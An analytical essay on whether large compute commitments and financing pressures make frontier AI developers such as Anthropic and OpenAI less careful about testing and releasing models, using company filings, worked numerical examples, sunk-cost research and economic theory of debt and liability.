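# Do financial stakes make AI developers less careful? Economic incentives and safety choices

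## How AI developers are financed and what safety choices they face

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. These companies decide how long to test a model, when to release it and who may use it, and each decision can involve a tradeoff between speed or revenue and the risk of harm. They also need very large sums of money, and some have promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars years in advance. Critics argue that such promises push developers to accept risks they would otherwise avoid. Others reply that reputation, law, customer demand and the companies' own interest in safety encourage caution. Assessing these arguments requires knowing who owes what to whom, when payment is due, and which decisions the money could plausibly affect.

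Most of the money goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to run experiments, train models and answer customers' requests. Data centres take years to build, so developers must order capacity before they know how much customers will buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a company that orders too little loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the tenth percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

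A developer that orders computing capacity early gains a lot when demand arrives. Anthropic's computing bill was roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the bill was only 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, largely because revenue had outgrown costs that the company had fixed in advance. Developers can also order late, but at higher prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts, and it gave this as one of the two main reasons it went from an operating profit to a loss.

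### Compute commitments and when they fall due

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not the developer uses it. Anthropic's commitments are the best documented, because the company had to describe them in its Form S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The terms below come from Zinner and from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

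| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | mid-2033 | After such a breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
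| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The SpaceXAI contracts are much less binding, and the $120.5 billion is a maximum that Anthropic may never reach. In all these deals, Anthropic pays mostly as the supplier builds and delivers capacity, so most of the money is not due when the contract is signed.

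Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations across all suppliers in its amended filing of 10 November 2026, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. On these figures, the yearly bill rises from about $71 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion over the next three and a quarter years.

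The headline total is a poor measure of what Anthropic is firmly committed to pay. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), roughly a quarter of it, $213.8 billion on the earlier count, is conditional or can be terminated. Some of those deals depend on a supplier first securing financing, buildings or permits. In November, Nick Patience, a technology analyst, noted that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale, a smaller data centre company, still lacked financing. But the total also leaves out an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

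Anthropic's customers have committed far less money than the company has committed to spend on computing. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." This mismatch between fixed payments and revenue that could fall quickly is the financial basis for the worry about safety.

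### How suppliers, lenders and shareholders share the risk

Other companies and investors share the risk of these contracts with the developer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one deal, which pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, a supplier that profits when more of these chips go into service, could take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom would then cover most of the senior lenders' remaining shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. Those lenders hold $30 billion of the debt. Investors in the other $4.5 billion have no such guarantee and are repaid after the senior lenders.

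The largest group of protected lenders accepts 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected group charges 8.5 per cent. The gap of 2.75 percentage points reflects both the guarantee and the order in which lenders are repaid, so the guarantee alone is worth at most that much. Google backs part of the $15.2 billion of loans for five data centre sites in a similar way.

Shareholders come last, and several suppliers are also large shareholders. Amazon values its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A supplier with such a stake may not want its customer to sell as much as possible as fast as possible, because an accident that wrecked Anthropic's value could cost Amazon more than losing the contract. In any case, the shares that such partners hold carry no votes,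 according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Some of Anthropic's financing depends directly on growth. Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion more on request, but it may defer part of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages, as Anthropic reaches milestones for the compute it takes up. A long product delay could put some of this money out of reach, but that risk looks low for now. Anthropic has told investors that it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, Zinner reports, and by the end of June it had drawn none of Google's money.

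### Financial positions in December 2026

Reports differ on how much Anthropic raised when it listed on Nasdaq in November, mainly because they count at different moments. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the figure at $81.3 billion, which covers the original offer of 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) gave the total as $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders selling their shares. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. Anthropic therefore took in about $117.6 billion before fees.

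Anthropic already held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together, the two sums come to about $250 billion, which is three and a half times the payments due in the first year and a little over half of those due before the end of 2030. The rest must come from customers or new investors. The company is close to breaking even on its operations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year arose almost entirely because the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow over the same months was positive.

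OpenAI is in a much tighter position. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Press accounts put its operating loss for the quarter at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion, likely because the lower figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, though an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. The company has also had trouble raising money. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to close it at the start of December. Investors complained about opaque accounts and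 how fast the company was using up cash.

Google and Meta pay for their models largely out of other businesses, mainly advertising. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, which is close to OpenAI's revenue for five months but only about 4 per cent of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. xAI is now a subsidiary of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and is called SpaceXAI. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its own listing in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX also rents computers to a competitor. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue.

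AI developers face quite different financial pressures while making similar products. If the need for money alone made developers careless, OpenAI would likely take the most risks at present, and Google and Meta the fewest.

### The choices that money could affect

A safety choice trades speed, revenue or capability against the chance of harm. The most familiar is how long to test. OpenAI spent about six months on testing and safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. A developer can also postpone a release, as OpenAI did in July 2025 to run more safety tests on a model that anyone would be able to download. Such a model cannot be recalled once people have copies. A developer can also restrict access rather than release a model fully or not at all. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and held back the full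 model until November.

Other safety choices take up computing power or reduce revenue. Chips used for safety research cannot also train the next model or serve paying customers, and they are scarce. Patience cites a November survey in which 62 per cent of companies using Anthropic's Claude had met usage limits that slowed or blocked their work in the previous month. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. A developer may also give up revenue by refusing a contract. After staff protests, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon.

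The most costly choice is to pause training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer agreed. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's current position is that it would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry.

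### Limits and prudence

Developers make some of these choices in advance by setting limits. A limit is a point at which a developer has said it will stop, delay or restrict training or release. Most limits appear in a safety framework, which is a published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. Companies have since rewritten several such promises.

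Crossing a threshold in a safety framework does not always restrict a developer. Rijo reports that on 2 November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and that in the next amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had. Meeting the definition brings extra safety requirements, but these restrict Anthropic only if they delay training or release.

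Prudence is how much speed, revenue or capability a developer gives up to lower the chance of harm by a given amount. It is hard to observe, and a company's total spending on safety does not measure it.

An invented example shows why. Suppose each week of delay costs a developer $100 million, and each week of testing halves the remaining chance of serious harm. The developer's first model starts with a 1 per cent chance and its second, more capable model with an 8 per cent chance. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each week of testing removes and how much the developer pays per point.

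| Week of testing | First model: points removed | Price per point | Second model: points removed | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $200m | 4 | $25m |
| 2 | 0.25 | $400m | 2 | $50m |
| 3 | 0.125 | $800m | 1 | $100m |
| 4 | 0.06 | $1.6bn | 0.5 | $200m |
| 5 | 0.03 | $3.2bn | 0.25 | $400m |

The developer tests the first model for two weeks. It is willing to pay $400 million per percentage point of risk removed but not $800 million, so its prudence lies somewhere between the two. It tests the second model for three weeks. This raises its safety spending by half, from $200 million to $300 million, and it can truthfully announce the increase. But it turns down a fourth week at $200 million per point, a price it paid for the first model. With unchanged prudence, it would have tested the second model for five weeks. It releases the second model with a 1 per cent chance of serious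 harm, four times the 0.25 per cent that remained in the first.

Suppose another week of testing costs *C* and lowers the risk by *Δp* points. A developer whose prudence is *λ* keeps testing as long as *C*/*Δp* is no greater than *λ*. A test can therefore get shorter because delay costs more, because a week of testing lowers the risk less, or because the developer becomes less prudent. If a week's delay to the first model cost $200 million instead of $100 million, the developer would stop after one week with its prudence unchanged, and the remaining risk to the public would be twice as large. Outsiders can usually find out how many weeks a test lasted and sometimes what the delay cost, but they can seldom measure *Δp*. Without it, they cannot tell from a shorter test alone which of the three has changed.

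## The argument from capital commitments, step by step

Critics who think that large compute commitments make developers careless rely on five premises, though they rarely state them all:

1. Developers owe large sums on fixed dates.
2. They can pay only if revenue or new funding arrives on time.
3. Caution postpones revenue or funding.
4. The people who decide bear that loss, but they bear little of the harm that caution would prevent.
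5. No opposing incentive is as strong.

If all five hold, commitments make developers less prudent.

Most published versions of the argument are about commercial pressure in general, including compute contracts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Dario Amodei is sincerely worried about AI but argues that the worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei did not delay Anthropic's listing. Before the listing, the blogger mhdempsey wrote in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that once developers have public investors to satisfy, their voluntary promises will have "a half-life measured in quarters".

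Amodei rejects the conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit", and that it had set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risks depends heavily on what developers choose to do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes that second essay's promise that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely.

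That promise does not directly answer the argument. Most safety choices are about whether to test for a few more weeks, not whether to stop altogether, and financial pressure could also affect what executives believe about safety. Amodei accepts part of the argument. The September essay says that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, and Quartz reports that a January 2026 essay called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". The disagreement is therefore about how strong the pressure is and what counteracts it. The first three premises are easier to check because they depend mostly on contracts and arithmetic.

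### How fixed the bills are

Anthropic fits the first premise fairly well. By EconoTimes's figures, it owes about $5.9 billion a month for the year starting in October 2026. The payment dates are more flexible than the amounts, because if a data centre opens six months late, the bill is usually postponed too.

Anthropic can also leave some contracts cheaply. Its SpaceX deal, the one with the 90-day exit, cost $1.25 billion a month when SpaceX disclosed it in May 2026, according to the investor site InterCapital. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. About two and a half to four months of saved rent would cover that, though Anthropic would still have to pay for any replacement capacity. The two companies have since enlarged the deal.

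The best-known figures for OpenAI, by contrast, are spending plans. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company told investors in February 2026 that its compute would cost around $600 billion, and that a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion. OpenAI can cut these plans without breaking a contract wherever it has not yet signed one, so neither total measures what it owes.

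### Whether payment depends on new money

For Anthropic, the second premise is false in the short run and probably true by the end of the decade. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, about $5.65 billion a month on Rijo's figures, it would take in $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. With the roughly $250 billion of cash it has after its share sale, it would have $538 billion to cover $451.6 billion of commitments over the same period. That would leave $86 billion, or about $1.7 billion a month, for salaries and everything else.

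This would probably not be enough. The commitments leave out an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, and if Anthropic paid for them in equal yearly instalments, those due by 2030 would use up the whole margin. But the shortfall would come years from now, and zero growth is a harsh assumption. Revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also had a credit line of roughly $15 billion in September, judging by the difference between its cash and the total liquidity Nolan gives. It could postpone a model by several months in 2027 and still pay all its bills.

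OpenAI does depend on new money. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the company's cash use roughly 80 per cent above its own forecast, with another $40 billion to follow in 2027. The 2027 figure assumes rapid revenue growth. OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). If revenue only doubled and spending stayed as planned, OpenAI would use about $75 billion instead of $40 billion. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that at the end of November OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year and had barely moved for two months.

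The premise hardly applies to Google or Meta, with their advertising income.

### What caution postpones

Whether caution postpones revenue depends on the kind of caution. Testing a new model for another month before release postpones whatever it would have earned in that month. But a developer that slows its research may earn more for a while, because research and paying customers compete for the same chips.

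Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI progress by moving compute out of research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, a developer cuts this research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute, which raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent and leaves more for safety work. The developer can sell much of the freed compute as long as customers want more capacity than they can get. Anthropic's usage limits suggest that its customers did want more in late 2026, and chips moved out of research could have replaced some of its costly short-term rentals.

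Slower research costs a developer money later, when its next model is late. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself. If that is right, slower research trades future revenue for present revenue, and the loss depends heavily on whether competitors slow down too.

Not every release brings in money, either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November to poor reviews from early testers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the same day that the company had much to do to make its models easier to work with. 虎嗅网 reports that the weak reception was one of the main reasons for OpenAI's flat revenue. The company had expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. Delaying such a model would have cost little, and might have paid for itself if OpenAI had used the time to improve the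 product. But extra safety testing would not necessarily have fixed what users disliked.

The third premise is therefore true of longer tests before a successful release, and much weaker for other forms of caution.

### Why a large bill need not cause haste

Even if a developer owes a great deal, needs revenue and would lose some by waiting, the bill is not necessarily a reason to hurry. If the developer is choosing between a release now and a release in three months, and would owe the same bill either way, the bill makes no difference to the choice.

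The cost of delay is what a developer loses by releasing a model later, compared with releasing it now. In the simplest case it is

cost of delay = months of delay × share of revenue the model would add × monthly revenue.

If a new model would add 10 per cent to Anthropic's monthly revenue of $5.65 billion, a three-month delay costs 3 × 0.1 × $5.65 billion, or about $1.7 billion. The table shows how much money Anthropic would have left for a three-month period after paying its compute bills, using the actual bills and two hypothetical amounts.

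| Compute bills per month | Left over if it releases now | Left over if it waits three months | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.9bn (half) | $9.8bn | $8.1bn | $1.7bn |
| $5.9bn (actual) | $1.0bn | −$0.7bn | $1.7bn |
| $11.8bn (double) | −$16.7bn | −$18.4bn | $1.7bn |

The delay costs the company the same $1.7 billion in every row. In the middle row, which uses the actual level of bills, that loss turns a small surplus into a shortfall of $0.7 billion. The argument from debt seems natural here because a finance director may well feel that the company can no longer afford to wait. But a company with $250 billion in cash can easily cover that shortfall.

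The sum is small for Anthropic. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts alone took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, slightly more than a month of delay would cost in this example. A real delay could cost more than the formula suggests, because it could also drive customers away. If Anthropic permanently lost 2 per cent of its revenue this way, it would lose roughly another $1.4 billion a year. That would be a strong reason to hurry, but it would come from competition for customers, so a developer with no debts would face it too.

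### When the bills do raise the cost of delay

The objection assumes that the developer can pay its bills in either case. When cash may run out, a delay can threaten the company's survival, so the size of the bills matters a great deal.

A hypothetical developer has $27 billion in cash and loses $3 billion a month, so its money will last about nine months. It will have a new model ready in four months. Investors will put in more money only after seeing the model, and the deal will take another three months, so the new money will arrive in month seven. The model would add $0.3 billion a month to revenue. If the developer runs out of cash before the new money arrives, its owners have a 5 per cent chance of losing a company worth $500 billion, an expected loss of $25 billion.

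| Delay | New money arrives | Revenue lost | Expected loss from running out of cash | Total cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 7 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One month | Month 8 | $0.3bn | $0 | $0.3bn |
| Two months | Month 9 | $0.6bn | $0 | $0.6bn |
| Three months | Month 10 | $0.9bn | $25bn | $25.9bn |

The third month costs $25.3 billion, more than eighty times as much as either of the first two. If the developer's bills were $1 billion a month lower and nothing else changed, its cash would last more than thirteen months, and a three-month delay would cost $0.9 billion. If the developer were willing to pay up to $5 billion for the safety gained in the third month, it would test for three months with the smaller bills and for two with the larger ones.

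The developer is equally prudent in both cases, and only the cost of the third month has changed. So the first three premises support a claim about the cost of delay, but the conclusion that developers become less prudent needs further support.

OpenAI resembles the invented developer in some ways. Its expected cash use this year is $3.75 billion a month, and it has had to give investors more time to join its current funding round, Dina reports. How close it is to such a cliff depends on its remaining cash and on whether its backers would rescue it. Real companies can usually act before they run out of cash, for example by cutting research, borrowing at high interest or selling shares at a lower price, so they are more likely to face bad terms than sudden collapse.

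The bills can also matter in a second way, because raising money on bad terms can be expensive in itself. A company that must raise money by a certain date needs to impress investors by then. OpenAI is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it would sell about 1.6 per cent of the company. Suppose a delayed model led investors to value it 20 per cent lower, at $1 trillion. OpenAI would then have to sell 2 per cent to raise the same sum. If the company is really worth $1.25 trillion, the extra 0.4 per cent costs its existing owners $5 billion. By comparison, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, so going three months without a model that adds 10 per cent would cost only $1 billion in sales. A company with smaller bills could wait to raise money until the model was out.

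OpenAI's recent trouble suggests that investors respond to visible progress, though speed did not persuade them. OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, according to 虎嗅网, so its funding round was already going slowly before the disappointing release of GPT-6.2. OpenAI could also address investors' complaints about its use of cash by spending less on research.

Some funding does not depend on progress in AI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. If Anthropic held back a model for testing, Amazon could keep delivering capacity, and Anthropic would still gain access to the credit.

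The bills can also matter much earlier, when the company agrees to pay them. Once a model is ready, Anthropic owes the same amount whether or not it releases the model. But Anthropic chose to take on those bills, and that choice can make later caution more expensive, even for a company with plenty of cash.

Contracts that require payment for unused capacity make a delay more expensive. Suppose that serving a new model takes 40 cents of compute for every dollar of revenue, and that a three-month delay loses the developer $1.7 billion of revenue. A developer that pays only for the compute it uses saves about $0.7 billion, so the delay costs it $1.0 billion. A developer that must pay for the capacity anyway loses the full $1.7 billion. It can reduce the loss if it has another good use for the idle chips, such as safety research or serving customers who are waiting for the older model. With compute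 as scarce as it was in late 2026, it would often have one.

A developer can also commit to so much capacity that only a rapid succession of better models could pay for it. Any delay then upsets its financial plan. Amodei replies that Anthropic plans for low growth, which should leave it a financial margin. As long as the company doesn't spend that margin on more growth, it would help Anthropic stay cautious as well as solvent, because money that can cover a slump in demand can also cover a postponed release. Of the three replies, this one seems the most important for Anthropic, which has little reason to fear running out of cash in the next year or two. It also means that the decision to examine is often the one to sign the contract, years before anyone tests the model.

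### Money already spent and money still owed

The common claim that a developer has "too much invested" to stop confuses money already spent with money it could still earn. Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model and then finds in testing that the model is dangerous. The $2 billion is a sunk cost. It is gone whether or not the company releases the model, so it should not affect the decision. Only future consequences should count, including the revenue the model could still earn and the harm it could do.

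A payment due next year may deserve some weight in deciding when to release, because it could exhaust the company's cash and because the company may be able to reduce it by ending a contract, renegotiating or reselling capacity. If the company can comfortably pay and cannot reduce the payment, the money owed is as irrelevant to the timing of a release as money already spent.

Many people count sunk costs anyway. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play an executive handing out research funds. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, and the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose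 own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for it.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer found a similar effect in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people to imagine running an aircraft company and deciding whether to spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar could not easily detect, although a competitor already had a better one. 17 per cent would spend the money, compared with 85 per cent when told that the company had already put $9 million into the project.

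Later results are mixed. *Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?* (J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues, 1993) found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 participants. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Richard Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated a simpler sunk-cost question with more than 6,000 people, asking whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket were somewhat keener to go than those who imagined having got it free, a small but real effect. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) pooled several decades of studies and found that sunk costs and personal responsibility were both associated with more escalation overall.

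There is also some evidence from real executives. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks tended to recognise more of their bad loans after senior managers had left, which fits the idea that people who approved a loan are slow to admit it has failed.

Commitments can reduce prudence itself this way, since the executives who sign large compute contracts often also decide how long to test. But none of these studies measured how people treat a danger to others. In Staw's experiment, the effect appeared when the earlier choice had turned out badly. If the same holds for AI developers, there would be more escalation at a company whose revenue falls short of its plans, as OpenAI's recently has, than at one whose bets have paid off.

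### A test for the causal claim

A company with large capital commitments may be careless for other reasons. To tell whether the commitments made it less careful, we have to ask how the same company would have acted with smaller ones, given the same rivals and the same beliefs about the dangers of AI. The commitments made it less careful if it would then have tested for longer or held back a model that it in fact released, but not if it would have done the same.

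The beliefs have to match at signing, not at release. If executives come to believe a model is safe partly because they need the revenue, that change of mind is one of the effects the comparison should measure.

"Smaller commitments" is also ambiguous. A company might have the same number of chips under contracts that are easier to leave, or it might have fewer chips. Changing only the contracts isolates the effect of the pressure to pay. With fewer chips, the company would also train weaker models, which might be safer even if the company were no more careful.

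Much of the critics' evidence does not pass this test. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the engineer's blog techtrenches.dev, compares Anthropic's valuations with the history of its promise to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. The company made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it in its policy at $183 billion, and had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion. The engineer expressly declines to claim that the valuation caused the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different reason, that pausing alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company's commitments, its competitors and its models had all grown meanwhile, so the dates fit either explanation. Karpf's point about the listing has a similar weakness, since Amodei may have put commercial success first, but a developer with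 few debts could do that too.

Better evidence would come from events that quickly change a company's finances and little else. Anthropic's share sale is a weak example. It nearly doubled the company's cash within days, so if a shortage of money had been shortening its tests, they should now get longer. But Anthropic was not short of money before, and the sale also brought in public shareholders who may want faster growth. OpenAI's unfinished funding round would be more informative. If it closes, a company under financial pressure will gain $20 billion while its rivals and its view of the dangers stay much the same. Researchers could then compare how long OpenAI tests models before and after the round, choosing models of similar capability because a developer might test a more dangerous model for longer whatever its finances.

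## Harm that falls on others, debt and the value a company stands to lose

The fourth premise in the argument from commitments is that the people who decide lose by being cautious but bear little of the harm that caution would prevent. Executives and shareholders can have different interests, but it is simplest to start with the company, meaning its shareholders as a group.

Shareholders can avoid the cost of a bad decision in three ways, which the public debate tends to confuse. Outsiders may suffer harm that the company never pays for, which economists call external harm. Lenders may absorb much of the loss when a gamble fails, which tempts owners to gamble. This is called risk-shifting. Finally, the company may not have enough money to pay the full damages a court orders. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little.

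| Problem | Who bears the loss | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| External harm | Outsiders who get no compensation | Making the company pay |
| Risk-shifting | Lenders | Less debt, or lenders with more control |
| Being judgment-proof | Victims whose claims exceed what the company has | Owners with more to lose |

### Harm the company never pays for

AI is already causing some external harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who didn't consent. The harm is well documented, but nobody has good data on how common it is. Most people who lose their savings to a scammer have no contract with the company whose model wrote the messages, and that company keeps the scammer's subscription fee.

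*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers who can see that a product is unsafe will pay less for it, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix a model that invents facts. It has no such reason to protect strangers, so the law has to do more to protect them.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that about 30 per cent of Anthropic's prospectus concerns risks, including catastrophes and lost jobs, but only as possible costs to the company. This shows that harm to outsiders becomes a financial matter for shareholders only when it costs the company money. It isn't evidence that Anthropic ignores other people's losses, because a prospectus is written for investors.

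Developers can lack a financial reason to prevent harm to others whether or not they are in debt. A developer with no loans or compute contracts has as little financial reason as an indebted one to prevent a scam that nobody will trace to it.

### Gambling with lenders' money

Debt creates a different problem, which Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own. Suppose a company owes its lenders 80. A cautious plan would make it worth 100 for certain. A hurried plan would make it worth either 150 or 30, with equal probability.

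| Plan | Company's value | Owners get | Lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Hurried, if it succeeds | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| Hurried, if it fails | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Hurried, on average | 90 | 35 | 55 |

The hurried plan destroys 10 of value on average, but the owners gain 15 because the lenders lose 25. Without debt, the owners would choose the cautious plan, which is worth 100, over the hurried one, which is worth 90 on average. If the company owes an amount *D* between 30 and 100, the owners get 100 − *D* from the cautious plan and an average of (150 − *D*)/2 from the hurried one, so they prefer the hurried plan once *D* is above 50.

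Lenders can anticipate such a gamble, and Jensen and Meckling argued that those who do will pay less for the company's promise to repay. In this example, they would lend 80 only in return for a promise of 130, because they would get 130 half the time and 30 the other half. The owners would then keep 10 on average, compared with 20 if they could have convinced the lenders that they would be cautious. Owners therefore have a reason to restrict their own choices before they borrow, and many loan contracts limit dividends or further borrowing. But Jensen and Meckling observed that a contract that ruled out every risky decision would have to be so detailed that the lenders would almost be managing the company themselves.

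Debt can also discourage spending on safety even when nobody is gambling. Suppose a company worth 100 owes 80 and has a 20 per cent chance of an accident that would cut its value to 30. A safeguard costing 10 would prevent the accident. Buying it would raise the company's expected value from 86 to 90, but the lenders' expected repayment would rise from 70 to 80 while the owners' share would fall from 16 to 10, so the owners refuse. Economists call this debt overhang. Hu, Yang and Zhu (2025) describe it as a reason for companies to invest too late, because owners pay the full cost and share the benefits with creditors. Debt overhang can also discourage spending on new chips and research, so heavy debt can slow a developer down as well as make it careless.

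These effects are strong only when a company's debts are large compared with its value. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations differ from ordinary debt, because Anthropic will receive computing capacity in return, and a supplier that it stopped paying could rent the chips to someone else. Even if all of it counted as debt, shareholders would hold more than 60 per cent of the combined value of debt and equity, compared with 20 per cent in the example, based on the company's value of about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Risk-shifting is therefore a weak explanation of Anthropic's present conduct. It would become a better one if the company's value collapsed while its obligations remained large.

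A plan that is risky for lenders may be harmless to everyone else. For example, a developer could lose its lenders' money by betting on a chip design that doesn't work. Harm can also come from a financially safe product, since a model that earns steady profits could help scammers for years. Risk-shifting endangers the public only when the same decision puts both money and safety at risk, as releasing a poorly tested model might.

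### Harm too large for the company to pay

A company with no debt can still take too little care if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of a person with $30,000 who faces a possible legal bill of $100,000. Because the person can lose only $30,000, they will take no more care than if the bill were $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

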